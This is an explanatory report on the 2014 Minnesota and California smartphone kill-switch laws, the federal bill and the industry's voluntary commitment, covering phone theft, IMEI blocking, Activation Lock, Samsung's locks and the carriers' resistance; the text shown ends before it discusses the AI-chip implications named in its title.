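# Smartphone kill-switch laws and what they imply for kill switches in AI chips

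## What is a smartphone kill switch, and how does it work?

A smartphone kill switch makes a phone unusable to anyone except its owner. It takes effect when the owner sends a remote command or when the phone fails an authorisation check. It is meant to discourage theft by destroying the resale value of stolen phones. Apple introduced its version, Activation Lock, in September 2013. In 2014 Minnesota and California passed laws requiring new smartphones to have anti-theft features. Police and prosecutors had led the campaign for these laws, and wireless carriers, which run mobile networks and sell phone service, had resisted it. Proposals to build remote-disable features into the chips that train and run AI systems have since raised the question of how far the phone precedent applies to those chips.

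People used the term "kill switch" loosely from the start. The GSMA, the worldwide trade association of mobile operators, complained that nobody had ever clearly defined it. Its *Anti-Theft Device Feature Requirements* (2016) defines a kill switch as a function inside the phone that, once triggered, stops the phone from working as intended until the owner authorises its reactivation.

### Phone theft in 2012 and 2013

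*SB 962* (2014), the Senate Rules Committee's staff analysis of the California bill, reports that more than half of all robberies in San Francisco in 2012, and three quarters of those in Oakland, involved the theft of a mobile device. It also cites an estimate that 1.6 million Americans had smartphones stolen that year. These figures came through the San Francisco District Attorney's Office, which sponsored the bill, so they should be treated with some caution. The national estimate does match one from Consumer Reports, which put the following year's figure at 3.1 million (Farrell, 2015, *Preventing phone theft and robbery*). Advisers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, said only that there were "at least one million" thefts a year, according to eWeek's *FCC Asks Wireless Carriers to Help Cut Smartphone Thefts by Q1 2015*. That minimum is consistent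 with a survey estimate of three million, but it leaves the true number very uncertain.

Thieves stole smartphones mainly to resell them, and seemed less interested in the large amount of personal data they held. A stolen phone could fetch up to $600 in the United States and more than $1,000 abroad, according to *Smartphone Kill Switch*, a 2014 explainer from Tom's Guide. The thief usually ran a factory reset, which erases the owner's data and restores the phone's original settings, and then sold it as an ordinary used phone.

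### The first remedy: blocking the handset's number

The industry first tried blocking stolen phones from the network rather than disabling the phones themselves. Every handset has a 15-digit serial number, the IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity), which it transmits to the network when switched on. Replacing the SIM card, which identifies the account to bill, doesn't change the IMEI. When an owner reports a theft, the carrier adds the IMEI to a list of stolen phones, and the network denies service to any handset on the list. Carriers share their lists through a database run by the GSMA, so a phone stolen from one carrier's customer should not work on another carrier's network. The four largest US carriers began to set up a shared list in 2012.

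Farrell, a criminologist at Simon Fraser University, finds the idea elegant in theory but spends much of the article explaining why it failed. The most obvious problem was limited coverage. The international database dated from 1996, yet a Canadian industry count in 2012 found only eight countries in which every network was connected and sharing its list daily, and another 16 in which some networks were connected. Even after the United States and Canada joined in 2013, a phone blocked at home still worked in most of the world, and the countries listed in the Canadian count as the main destinations for stolen phones did little or no blocking.

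Thieves could also change a phone's IMEI. The FCC's *Report of Technological Advisory Council (TAC) Subcommittee on Mobile Device Theft Prevention* (2015) recounts that some manufacturers had built back doors into their phones so that repair staff could alter the IMEI, and that outsiders found them. Farrell cites an estimate that between 5 and 8 percent of the phones in use in Britain had altered IMEIs. Britain had outlawed the practice in 2002, but the United States had no such ban in 2015, and websites there openly advertised the service. An altered phone needs an IMEI that the network will accept, generally one copied from a legitimate phone, so two phones end up with the same IMEI. Vodafone Ireland looked for such duplicates and blocked them. Farrell thinks other networks could have done the same without much difficulty.

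Export clearly gave thieves a way round the list, but nobody knows how many stolen phones went abroad. The FCC's advisers admitted that they had no figures. Farrell found only one attempt to measure the trade. The British network O2 sent its list of stolen handsets to networks in other countries and asked them to look for calls, and the handsets turned up around the world. Farrell also gives a reason to doubt that the trade was large, since researchers who studied exports of stolen cars from Britain found far fewer than commentators had assumed.

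Even a successful block cut off only a phone's mobile service. The GSMA conceded that a blocked smartphone can still go online over Wi-Fi, update its software and download apps. British police now want phone makers to close this gap by denying stolen phones access to the makers' online services. Blocking also depended on victims reporting the theft to their carrier, which not all of them did, and on carriers acting on the report, which some smaller American carriers did not.

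### Locating, locking, wiping and disabling

By 2013, Apple's Find My iPhone and Google's Android Device Manager let owners do several things to a missing phone remotely, which people debating kill switches often conflated. Locating a phone means finding it on a map or making it ring. Locking it means requiring a passcode to access its contents. Wiping it erases the owner's data. Disabling it stops it from working for anyone else, and must survive a factory reset to be effective.

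Only disabling the phone does much to lower its resale price. Wiping protects the owner's privacy but leaves a blank, working phone that the thief can sell. A screen lock was little better, since in 2014 a thief could reset almost any model without the PIN. Remote commands also need a connection, so a thief could block them by turning the phone off or putting it in airplane mode before the owner noticed the loss.

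The FCC's advisers distinguished between two kinds of anti-theft feature, which explains how later designs got round this. The first kind is a command that the owner has to send after the theft. The second is a "background" feature, which the owner turns on once, usually during set-up, and which then protects the phone continuously, even if nobody notices it is missing. Activation Lock is a background feature, so "kill switch" is a slightly misleading name for it. Nobody has to send a signal to disable the phone, because it fails a check the next time someone tries to set it up.

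### Activation Lock, step by step

1. The owner turns on Find My, Apple's service for finding lost devices, and Activation Lock comes on with it. Apple then stores the owner's account name on its activation servers and links it to that particular phone.

2. When the phone goes missing, the owner can mark it as lost. This locks the screen with a passcode and displays a message with a number to call. The owner can also erase the phone remotely. Both steps are useful, but Activation Lock works without them.

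3. The thief erases the phone in order to sell it. The owner's data disappears. The record on Apple's servers stays where it was.

4. Somebody, perhaps a buyer in another country, starts to set the phone up. Just after the screen for choosing a Wi-Fi network, the phone sends Apple's server a request for an activation certificate, a digital permission to finish the set-up. Apple's *Activation Lock security*, part of the company's technical security guide, describes this exchange.

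5. Because the server has the phone linked to an account, the phone asks for the login details of the person who turned the lock on. Without them the server issues no certificate, and the set-up program goes no further.

6. If the owner gets the phone back, the owner enters the password and the phone activates as usual.

The lock does not damage the phone. It still powers on, and on recent versions of the software it shows the words "iPhone Locked to Owner". The lock avoids two weaknesses of IMEI blocking. It works in any country, whatever the local carriers do, because the server belongs to the manufacturer. And a buyer cannot simply use the phone on Wi-Fi, because it has to pass the check before it will do anything useful.

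AppleInsider's *Apple's Activation Lock drives iPhone thefts down 40% in San Francisco* calls Activation Lock the first commercially available kill switch for a mobile operating system, and as the title indicates, reported thefts fell in some cities after its release. Every new Apple device already had to contact Apple before it would run, so the company could add an ownership check to that step.

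The lock can also cause problems for legitimate owners and buyers. Apple warns that an owner who forgets the password and cannot reset it may be unable to reactivate the phone. Apple's technicians cannot repair a phone while the lock is on. Buyers of used iPhones have to make sure the seller has first removed the phone from the old account, and Apple advises them to give the phone back if it requires someone else's password.

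### Samsung's locks and the use of firmware

In 2013, most Android phones could be set up as new after a reset without contacting a server. Samsung tried two ways to compensate for this.

Samsung released Reactivation Lock on the Galaxy Note 3 in September 2013. The owner opened an account directly with Samsung, and the phone used a protected area of memory, which a factory reset does not clear, to record that the lock was on. After a reset, the phone checked this record and required the password. Samsung's decisive record was therefore in the handset, unlike Apple's, which was on a server. Other Android makers would have needed similar hardware to copy Samsung's design.

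Samsung's more ambitious plan involved LoJack, a product of the Canadian company Absolute Software that had previously tracked stolen laptops and tablets. LoJack consisted of an app that the owner used to control it and code in the firmware, the low-level software that runs before and beneath the operating system. InformationWeek's *LoJack Comes To Android Tablets* used a Lenovo tablet as an example to explain how the tracking program survived a reset. The program sat in the device's recovery firmware as well as in Android, so if a thief reinstalled Android, which would erase a purely software-based tracker, the firmware put the program back.

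According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Samsung Galaxy S4 made with new tracking feature*, "killing" a Galaxy S4 meant that nobody could install a new operating system on it. A thief could remove the tracker only by destroying the firmware, which would ruin the phone. The kill command had to reach the phone, so a phone that stayed offline would presumably escape it. But a smartphone that can never go online is worth little, and with the code still in place, the phone would receive the command once a buyer connected it.

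The firmware code did nothing by itself, however. Absolute Software promised protection against a factory reset only "once the app is installed by the user and activated" (*LoJack for Mobile Devices Now Available on the Latest Samsung GALAXY Devices*, 2013). The service cost about $30 a year. In September 2013 Samsung proposed to preinstall the app on many of its US phones, make the disabling function free and charge only for help recovering the phone. The carriers did not accept the offer, Computerworld reported, so a handful of Samsung models went on sale with the firmware code but no free way to use it.

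### Soft and hard kill switches

All these products are soft kill switches, which the rightful owner can reverse. A hard kill switch would disable the phone permanently. In June 2013, San Francisco District Attorney George Gascón and New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman launched the Secure Our Smartphones (S.O.S.) Initiative, a coalition of prosecutors, police and officials. In their mission statement, they spoke of giving a stolen phone "the value of a paperweight", which Tom's Guide took as a demand for a hard switch. By spring 2014, the bills in California, Minnesota and Congress all specified a soft one.

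There were strong engineering arguments against a hard switch. It is difficult to disable a smartphone permanently without physically damaging it, because someone can probably load new firmware or a new operating system. A phone in airplane mode may also never receive a kill signal sent by radio. And if the signal were sent by mistake, or imitated as a prank, the owner would lose the phone for good, whereas a soft switch would only cause some trouble with a password. The GSMA, which was also concerned about who could trigger a switch, advised against any central mechanism for disabling phones and wanted owners to be able to disable only the handsets registered to them.

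A soft switch is weaker because it can be reversed. Farrell pointed out that a phone its owner can revive is not dead, and that thieves might learn to revive it too, just as they had learned to change IMEI numbers. They could generally do this by finding a flaw in the software or getting hold of the owner's login details. The FCC's advisers described the locks on the market as "already and perhaps always possible to circumvent". Reversibility seems worth that weakness, but a soft lock stays effective only if manufacturers keep repairing it for as long as stolen phones are worth having.

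### The thief's arithmetic

Car stereos gave some reason to think that locks could discourage theft. By 2014, car stereo thefts had fallen to half their early-1990s level, according to FBI figures cited by Tom's Guide, partly because many factory-fitted stereos need a code after being disconnected from the battery. Factory stereos had also improved, so fewer drivers bought separate ones, which were easier to steal. For phones, the deterrent effect depends mainly on how much a thief expects to earn, which in turn depends on the share of phones with a lock.

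Suppose a stolen phone is worth $400 if it works and $60 for parts if it is locked, and the thief cannot tell beforehand whether the lock is on. If *p* is the share of phones with a working lock, the average stolen phone is worth 400 × (1 − *p*) + 60 × *p* dollars, or 400 − 340*p*.

| Share of phones with the lock on | Average value of a stolen phone (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| None | $400 |
| Half | $230 |
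| Nine in ten | $94 |
| All | $60 |

If a thief will not risk arrest for less than $100, stealing remains worthwhile until about 88 percent of phones have locks. With locks on half of all phones, a stolen phone still brings in more than $200 on average. A lock that half of owners use therefore greatly reduces what thieves earn, but this thief may still keep stealing.

The default setting matters so much because owners have little reason to turn the lock on themselves. Thieves whom Farrell and a colleague interviewed for earlier research chose models that looked valuable and easy to resell. A thief can see which model someone is holding but not whether its lock is on, so turning it on does little to save the owner from being robbed. It slightly lowers what thieves expect to get from any phone, which benefits owners who leave the lock off just as much. Owners therefore tend not to turn it on,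 and many did not. RCR Wireless News' *Does the kill switch work?* gave one possible reason for the uneven early results, which was that many users had never activated the software, "and thieves know this".

Manufacturers could greatly change the share of phones with the lock on by changing the default setting. Activation Lock was optional when it came out, but Apple later turned on Find My iPhone by default in iOS 8, Digital Trends reported. In December 2014 the FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, wrote to the big carriers asking for locking, wiping and restoring to work by default on all devices within months, and the FCC's *Comments Sought on Technological Advisory Council Report on Mobile Device Theft Prevention* (2014) sought public comment on the same idea. Samsung shipped the Galaxy Note 3 with Reactivation Lock on, but issued an update that turned it off by default after finding that owners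 who had never heard of the feature were locking themselves out. If a lock is on by default, owners also need to know that it is there and remember their passwords.

This calculation assumes that no lock can be bypassed. If thieves, or the dealers they sell to, can open one in five locked phones, then locking 90 percent of phones has the same effect as putting unbreakable locks on 72 percent. The average value of a stolen phone rises from $94 to about $155, which is again above the $100 that makes theft worthwhile for the thief in our example.

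The resale value of parts also limits how much a kill switch can deter theft. A thief willing to steal a phone for $50 will keep stealing even if every phone has a lock, because the parts alone sell for $60. Activation Lock, in its original 2013 form, could stop a phone from being set up again, but it didn't reduce the value of the phone's parts.

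## What did the Minnesota and California laws require?

Minnesota's governor signed the country's first smartphone anti-theft law on 14 May 2014, and California's governor signed SB 962 on 25 August. Both laws applied to phones made on or after 1 July 2015. The press called both kill-switch laws, but only California's required a kill switch.

### Minnesota's rule for new phones

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740* requires new smartphones sold in the state to come with "antitheft functionality" or be able to download it, at no charge to the buyer. It does not define the term, and it does not require manufacturers to let owners disable a phone remotely or to make the feature survive a factory reset. A free app that shows the phone on a map would probably satisfy a literal reading of the law, and Apple, Google and Microsoft all offered one already.

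MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* quoted Sean Hollister of The Verge, who had noticed this and thought the law toothless. Many reporters had not noticed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law*, for example, reported that the law required a soft kill switch on every new cellphone. The law also doesn't cover tablets, although some press reports said it did. Its definition of a smartphone expressly excludes tablets, laptops, e-readers and basic phones.

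The confusion is understandable, because an earlier House draft used and defined the term "kill switch". As it stood in late March, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 1952* (2014) would have required a stolen phone to stop working on any carrier's network worldwide. Nobody could have reactivated it without a passcode, even after reprogramming it or removing the SIM card, and the owner had to be able to reverse the block. Carriers and manufacturers would have been jointly liable for compliance, and a carrier that served a non-compliant phone would have had to insure it against theft at its own expense. Seven weeks later, little remained of the draft except the rule that owners should not pay extra.

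Minnesota's legislators asked the industry to define the antitheft tool that the law required. Manufacturers, operating-system companies and carriers had until 15 January 2015 to describe the "baseline antitheft tool" they would use to comply, and to show that people with disabilities could use it. Seventeen companies replied together in the *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality*. They copied their definition from a voluntary commitment that CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, had announced a month before Dayton signed the law, so in practice Minnesota's standard was what the industry had already promised to do.

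### Minnesota's rules for used phones

Most of the Minnesota law concerns dealers who buy used phones, and this part took effect on 1 July 2014, a year before the kill-switch requirement. Dealers must record each purchase, including the seller's name, address and photo-ID number. The seller must sign a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the phone is not stolen. Dealers must keep these records for three years and show them to police on request. A camera in the shop must record the face of everyone who comes in to sell a phone, and dealers may not buy from anyone under 18. They may not pay in cash, only by electronic transfer or a cheque posted to a specific address. Police with probable cause to think that a phone is stolen can stop the dealer from selling it for 30 days. A dealer who deliberately breaks the rules commits a misdemeanour.

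These rules could deter theft even if no phone had a lock, because a shop that bought a stolen phone would have a record of the thief's name and face. But the rules have large gaps. Online marketplaces that only connect buyers with sellers need not keep records, and the trade-in programmes of carriers and manufacturers are exempt. Pawnbrokers are also exempt, as Eleff (2014) noted in *Reducing cell phone theft*, a summary for Minnesota's House of Representatives. A thief could also sell privately to a stranger.

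Minnesota later loosened the cash ban. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 113--H.F.No. 3225* (2018) allows an automated kiosk inside a shop to pay cash for phones. A live employee must monitor the kiosk remotely, and it must photograph the seller's identification and report every purchase to the police.

### California's SB 962, clause by clause

The California Code's *Section 22761* (2017), which now contains the requirements of SB 962, is far more specific than Minnesota's law. It covers smartphones that can use LTE, the fourth-generation mobile network, or its successors. Like Minnesota's law, it excludes tablets. It also exempts second-hand sales and models introduced before 2015 that the manufacturer could not reasonably re-engineer.

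Each phone must include a "technological solution" that can disable its "essential features" for anyone but an authorized user. The essential features are voice calls, text messages and internet browsing, including the use of apps. IMEI blocking doesn't meet this requirement, because a blocked phone can still browse over Wi-Fi. A disabled phone may still call or text 911, receive emergency alerts and call an emergency number the owner chose beforehand.

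The manufacturer can use software, hardware or both, so Apple's server check and Samsung's record in protected memory were both acceptable. The lock must withstand a factory reset and a downgrade, in which someone installs an older version of the operating system that may lack the lock. It must also prevent anyone except an authorized user from reactivating the phone on a wireless network. Most Android phones on sale in 2013 would not have met these requirements.

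The lock must be reversible, so that an authorized user who gets the phone back can restore it. A hard kill switch, which disables a phone permanently, would therefore violate the law. The statute never defines "authorized user", although nearly every clause depends on the term. Its meaning is obvious when one adult buys one phone, but less so when an employer supplies the phone or a parent pays for it.

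During set-up, the phone must "prompt" the authorized user to turn the lock on. The user can decline, or turn it off later at any time. Only the user or someone they have chosen for the task may do this, so a carrier or shop cannot switch the lock off without the user's permission before handing the phone over.

It is not entirely clear whether the lock has to be on by default. The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2014) describes a lock that becomes operational during set-up unless the user opts out. It compares the aim to herd immunity, for which 80 to 95 percent of people may need a vaccine before a disease stops spreading. But a prompt to enable the lock is weaker than a default. A phone that asked a neutral yes-or-no question would seem to satisfy the law's wording, and the lock might then be off on many more phones.

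Anyone who knowingly sells a non-compliant phone at retail in California faces a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone. Only the attorney general, a district attorney or a city attorney can sue to collect it. Manufacturers face the penalty only if they also sell at retail, as Apple does, but they would lose the California market if retailers refused to stock their phones.

Sellers are also not liable to the state or to the customer if a hacker defeats the lock, unless the manufacturer or operating-system provider had warned them before the sale that no patch or other fix was possible. Customers can still sue on other grounds, such as false advertising.

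The law also bars cities and counties from imposing their own requirements for such technology. Elsewhere in the country, a Chicago alderman had a local kill-switch proposal pending that spring. Under another clause, government requests to cut off service through the lock must meet the conditions in section 7908 of the Public Utilities Code.

### One stolen phone under California's text

Suppose Ana buys a new phone from a shop in Oakland in September 2015. During set-up, the phone asks whether she wants the anti-theft feature, and she accepts. If she had declined, the shop would still have complied with California's law, but a thief could have used or resold the phone much more easily.

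Under the California Code, the lock has to work only once somebody has "initiated and successfully communicated" it to the phone. Suppose a thief snatches Ana's phone on a train and turns it off, and she then sends the command to disable it from the manufacturer's website. The command can't reach the phone while it is off, so the delay doesn't break the law.

That evening the thief erases the phone, including Ana's contacts and photographs. The lock has to stay in place, and it should also stay if he installs an older operating system. He needs Ana's password to set the phone up.

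A thief can still sell a locked phone to a buyer who does not check it. Other laws forbid selling stolen goods, but the sale does not violate California's section 22761, which does not cover the second-hand market. The buyer is left with a phone that can call 911 and do little else, and the section gives them no right to a refund or an unlocked phone.

A month later the police find the phone and return it to Ana. California law requires the phone to work again once she enters her password. The law does not require anyone to restore her photographs, so she gets them back only if she had a backup.

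In Minnesota, the same phone could have complied with only a downloadable tracking app. The factory reset might have removed the app, leaving the thief with a working phone to sell. But to sell it to a dealer, he would have had to show photo ID, be filmed and wait for his money.

### The federal bill and the industry's commitment

Representative José Serrano of New York introduced a federal bill, the *Smartphone Theft Prevention Act* (2014), in the House that February, and Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota introduced the same bill in the Senate. The industry's alternative was CTIA's *Smartphone Anti-Theft Voluntary Commitment* (2014). When CTIA announced it on 15 April, it had 14 signatories, including Apple, Google, Samsung and the four largest carriers. Manufacturers and operating-system companies promised a free anti-theft tool, and the carriers promised to allow it on their phones.

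| | Minnesota law | California law | Federal bill, February 2014 | CTIA commitment, April 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | New smartphones | New smartphones | Any personal device with mobile service, including tablets | New smartphone models |
| Starting point | Phones made from 1 July 2015 | Phones made from 1 July 2015 | Devices made or imported from 1 January 2015 | Models first made after July 2015 |
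| Remote disabling | Not mentioned | Calls, texts, internet and apps | On every network in the world, even with the device off | Yes, but a PIN or password lock is enough |
| Remote erasing of data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Block on reactivation after a reset | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | "To the extent technologically feasible" |
| Reversible by the owner | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
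| Prompt at set-up | No | Yes, with a right to opt out | No | No |
| Free to the owner | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty | None in the section | $500 to $2,500 per phone, against the seller | Amount left to the FCC | None |

The federal bill was the most demanding of the four and may have been impossible to meet. Its clause on switched-off phones looks like a demand for worldwide IMEI blocking, since a phone can't respond to a command while it is off, and nobody had come close to achieving such blocking. The bill allowed the FCC to accept an equivalent technology. It gave control of the switch to the "account holder", the person with the carrier account, and put the main duty on the carrier. California instead required the manufacturer or operating-system provider to supply the lock, which suited the way Activation Lock already worked.

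CTIA's promise included most of the functions that California's law required, but it was looser in three important ways. Manufacturers could offer the tool as a download, which owners had little reason to install. They promised to block reactivation only as far as was technically feasible. The promise also covered only models first made after July 2015, so manufacturers could keep making older models without the tool. California's law covered every phone made after that date, except older models that could not reasonably be re-engineered.

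The federal bill and CTIA's anti-theft commitment both moved somewhat closer to California's position in 2015. Klobuchar reintroduced the bill that April with a prompt at set-up and a right to opt out, and left the decision about tablets to the FCC. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB1076* (2015). In October, CTIA (2015) added a promise that owners of models first made after July 2016 would have a readily available option to turn the tool on or off. CTIA was responding to FCC chairman Wheeler's request for locks that worked by default. The promise was clearly less than Wheeler had wanted, but he accepted it, and he applauded the industry for keeping its word in *Chairman Wheeler Statement on Fulfillment of Smartphone Anti-Theft Commitment by CTIA* (2016).

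### Amendments and enforcement

Neither state seems to have changed its rule for new phones. The history line in Minnesota Statutes' *Smartphone Antitheft Protection* (2025) lists only the 2014 act. LegalFina's *Section § 22760* reproduces a more recent copy of that section of the California code and its neighbours, and the wording matches the original. A failed bill in the California Legislature (2016) would have added a section right after the state's phone rule, with a penalty of $2,500 for each phone that its maker could not decrypt.

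No prosecutor is known to have sued a seller under California's section, although a quiet settlement could easily have escaped notice. The law could still have had an effect without lawsuits. The penalty applies only to knowing sales, and large retailers had little reason to stock a phone that could cost them up to $2,500 each time they sold one.

It is uncertain whether anyone could enforce Minnesota's rule. The section on new phones, 325F.698, has no penalty of its own. Minnesota Statutes' *Remedies* (2025) allows the attorney general or a county attorney to seek an injunction against violations of sections 325F.68 to 325F.70, a range that includes the phone rule by number. Since 2023, injured consumers have also been able to sue over violations of those sections. But the court's power to grant an injunction refers to practices covered by a different section, 325F.69, so a manufacturer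 could argue that it does not extend to the phone rule. A plaintiff would also have to persuade a judge that a phone lacked "antitheft functionality", a term whose meaning is unclear.

### How one standard spread nationwide

In March 2014 the law firm Wiley warned its clients that state bills were diverging so much that they might split the national phone market. Its article, *Varied “Kill Switch” Legislation Could Balkanize National Mobile Device Markets*, noted that companies design, make and distribute phones nationally and might find it difficult or impossible to meet conflicting rules.

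The two laws that passed did not conflict, however. A phone that met California's rules also met Minnesota's if the lock was free, so a manufacturer could build one version to the stricter standard and sell it everywhere. Otherwise, it would have to make a separate model for California or give up what the Assembly committee called the "massive California smartphone market".

The manufacturers' plans fit this explanation. According to the *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality*, Samsung had Reactivation Lock on most models of the Galaxy S5 and some of the Note 3, and intended to add it to more models "for compliance with state laws". Microsoft's existing service could lock a Windows phone only until someone reset it, but the company promised new features by July 2015 that would keep a thief out even after a reset or a fresh installation of the operating system. LG planned to put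 its lock on all Android smartphones it shipped after 1 July 2015. Qualcomm, which makes chips for many brands of phone, was about to offer manufacturers a hardware-based lock.

It is harder to tell how much of this the laws caused. Apple released Activation Lock before either state acted, and CTIA's nationwide commitment also came before both laws. On 1 July 2015, the day the two state requirements began, CTIA's *Wireless Industry Delivers on Smartphone Anti-Theft Voluntary Commitment* (2015) announced that the industry had fulfilled its promise and presented this as voluntary. Samsung's reference to state laws is evidence that legislation at least sped things up. California's law probably mattered more than Minnesota's, because only California's made a lock that survives a reset a condition of sale, rather than something manufacturers would provide where feasible.

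## Who fought over the laws, and how was carrier resistance overcome?

The campaign for kill switches first targeted handset makers. Gascón and Schneiderman launched the S.O.S. Initiative in June 2013, and Schneiderman hosted a summit in New York the same day with Apple, Samsung, Microsoft and Google, which then owned the phone maker Motorola. The launch announcement, which appears in full in Hawai'i Free Press' *Hawaii AG Joins 'Secure Our Smartphones' Initiative* (2013), gave the coalition five tasks, none of which concerned carriers. They included working with manufacturers to make a kill switch a standard feature and investigating "impropriety on the part of manufacturers".

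Most of the founding members held public office. They included seven other state attorneys general (among them Lori Swanson of Minnesota), the police chiefs of Chicago, Boston and Philadelphia, and Mark Leno, the California state senator who later wrote SB 962. New York's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, who was trustee of the state's pension fund, wrote in that role to the chief executives of the four companies to ask what each was doing "to protect its brand". Consumers Union, the policy arm of Consumer Reports, also joined, so the best-known estimates of national phone theft came from an organisation with a stake in the campaign.

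Apple announced Activation Lock that week. Such a feature takes months to build, so the summit itself probably didn't prompt it. In July, prosecutors brought state and federal security experts to San Francisco to try to defeat Activation Lock on an iPhone 5 and LoJack on a Samsung Galaxy S4, according to the Associated Press report *Carriers reject kill switch for stolen smartphones* (Collins, 2013).

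London joined the Secure Our Smartphones initiative in August. Thieves there were taking about 10,000 handsets a month, according to the Mayor of London's *Boris Johnson Joins International "Secure Our Smartphones" Initiative* (2013), and Mayor Boris Johnson had already written to the manufacturers' British heads in July. On 12 November, Schneiderman and Delaware's attorney general, Beau Biden, led a group of 31 attorneys general in writing to smartphone makers, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Attorney General Biden leads call for smartphone makers to take steps* (2013). Six days later, Gascón criticized the carriers.

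### Samsung's offer and the emails

On 18 November Gascón said that AT&T, Verizon Wireless, Sprint, T-Mobile and US Cellular had refused to let Samsung preload LoJack on its phones as a standard feature. Computerworld explained that carriers sold most phones in the United States and that Samsung needed their approval to preinstall an app.

In July, Samsung officials told Gascón's office that carriers were resisting kill switches. Prosecutors also read emails between a Samsung senior vice president and a software developer. According to one from August, Samsung had already put the software on some phones that were ready to ship, and the carriers had ordered the company to remove it as a standard feature. Gascón said the emails "suggest" that the carriers wanted to keep collecting billions of dollars in theft insurance premiums.

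Schneiderman wrote to the five carriers in December to ask why they had accepted Activation Lock but rejected a similar feature from Samsung, and whether their ties to Asurion, the dominant phone insurer, had influenced them. He also noted that all five had made the same decision at about the same time, which raised the possibility of collusion. His office said it might open an antitrust investigation, depending on the replies, according to HuffPost's *New York Attorney General Pressures Wireless Carriers For Rejecting Phone Theft Fix*.

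The carriers gave different accounts of what had happened. In Reuters' *US carriers deny opposing 'kill switch'* (2013), Sprint denied rejecting a kill switch from Samsung, and Verizon said no manufacturer had offered it one. AT&T and T-Mobile referred questions to CTIA, which did not directly address whether its members had accepted the software. Verizon then changed its account, telling Computerworld that it had worked with Samsung to evaluate a free kill switch and that Samsung had concluded there were "unresolved technical and logistical issues". Later it said that the app "did not pass the evaluation process", which is hard to distinguish from the rejection it still denied.

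The evidence that the carriers turned Samsung down is fairly good. John Livingstone, then chief executive of Absolute Software, confirmed that Samsung had made the offer and that the five carriers "were not interested". He was not a neutral witness, since Absolute made LoJack and stood to gain from the deal, but Verizon's eventual admission supports part of his account. Livingstone placed the proposal in September, which is later than both the August email about removing the software and Samsung's July complaint of resistance. Samsung may have approached the carriers informally before making a full offer.

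The emails are much weaker evidence of the carriers' motives. Nobody at a carrier wrote the messages Gascón described, which at best recorded what a Samsung executive and a software developer believed about the carriers' reasons. Either might have guessed wrong or had an interest in blaming somebody else. The public knew of the emails mainly through Gascón, who was leading the campaign and chose which parts to describe, and Samsung declined to discuss them. An order to remove the software is equally consistent with a wish to protect insurance income and with a failed technical review.

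### Did the carriers fear for their insurance income?

The carriers had money at stake. Customers paid $7 to $11 a month for phone insurance, plus a deductible of up to $200 for a replacement, and Asurion paid the carriers for every policy they sold. The trade publication Warranty Week estimated that customers of the four largest carriers would pay more than $7.8 billion in premiums in 2013, according to HuffPost.

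That figure overstates what a kill switch could have cost them. It counts premiums before subtracting claims and Asurion's share. The policies also covered loss and damage, which a kill switch doesn't prevent. Campaigners often added that replacing phones was a $30 billion business, but that figure also included lost phones. With less theft, insurers would pay fewer claims, so their profits could rise at first. Profits would fall only if enough customers then decided they no longer needed cover or if competition pushed premiums down.

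Schneiderman's question about Apple is harder for the carriers to answer. If hackers could hijack a kill switch, Activation Lock should have worried the carriers too. But they may have had less say over it. Ojas Rege of the security company MobileIron told Collins that Activation Lock dealt with theft "without the carriers having to do anything". Apple built it into the iPhone's operating system, whereas Samsung was asking carriers to approve an extra app. This would explain why the carriers could block Samsung's app but not Activation Lock, though it would not explain why they wanted to block either.

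Rege also doubted that profit was behind the resistance to kill switches, arguing that manufacturers care most about creating the next great feature. That may well be true of manufacturers, but it isn't evidence about the carriers. The insurance theory therefore remains plausible but unproven.

### CTIA's objections

CTIA's main argument was that someone other than the owner might trigger the switch. In an FCC filing titled "Why a 'Kill Switch' isn't the answer", the association warned that the kill message might be a special text message, which a hacker could misuse to disable a phone permanently, Computerworld reported. CTIA pointed out that the Department of Defense, Homeland Security and police forces used mobile phones too, according to Collins.

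The risk was real, but the argument was about a permanent kill switch. That was a fair reading of the S.O.S. launch announcement, which described a switch that would leave stolen devices "permanently disabled". The argument was much weaker against reversible locks such as Activation Lock and LoJack, but CTIA and its allies kept using it. In a joint letter of May 2014, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection, they said SB 962 required a switch that made a phone "permanently inoperable", although the bill by then required a reversible one.

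CTIA preferred the shared database of stolen phones. The Star Tribune reported that Jamie Hastings, the CTIA vice president who handled state legislation, conceded to Minnesota legislators that the database was not active in China, one of the busiest markets for stolen phones. CTIA also objected to having a different rule in every state. That seems its most reasonable objection in principle, although the state laws turned out to be compatible.

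### Minnesota and the April pledge

A series of violent robberies around the University of Minnesota that began in autumn 2013 prompted Minnesota's legislation. According to the Star Tribune, university police chief Greg Hestness said that 62 percent of robberies on campus were related to cellphones and that robbers had used a gun in half of the incidents on and around campus. Elsewhere in the area, thieves at the Mall of America badly beat Mark Andrew, a former Minneapolis mayoral candidate, and took his phone.

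Representative Joe Atkins introduced his bill to start a discussion and press carriers into offering a kill switch themselves, according to the Minnesota Daily's *House mulls kill switch bill*. At its first hearing, in February 2014, he called it "a foot on the gas pedal" and said he would see no need for a law if the whole industry installed kill switches (Simons 2014, *Smartphone 'kill switch' bill receives pushback from wireless industry*). John Marinho, CTIA's vice president for technology, replied that the bill rested on a misunderstanding of wireless networks and devices.

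Marinho had a point about the early draft. Critics outside the industry also objected to it, including the Center for Democracy & Technology (2014), a civil liberties group. The draft required the switch to wipe a phone and companies to be able to reverse the wipe. The group argued that if "wipe" meant deleting the data completely, companies could comply only by keeping a copy of everything on everybody's phone.

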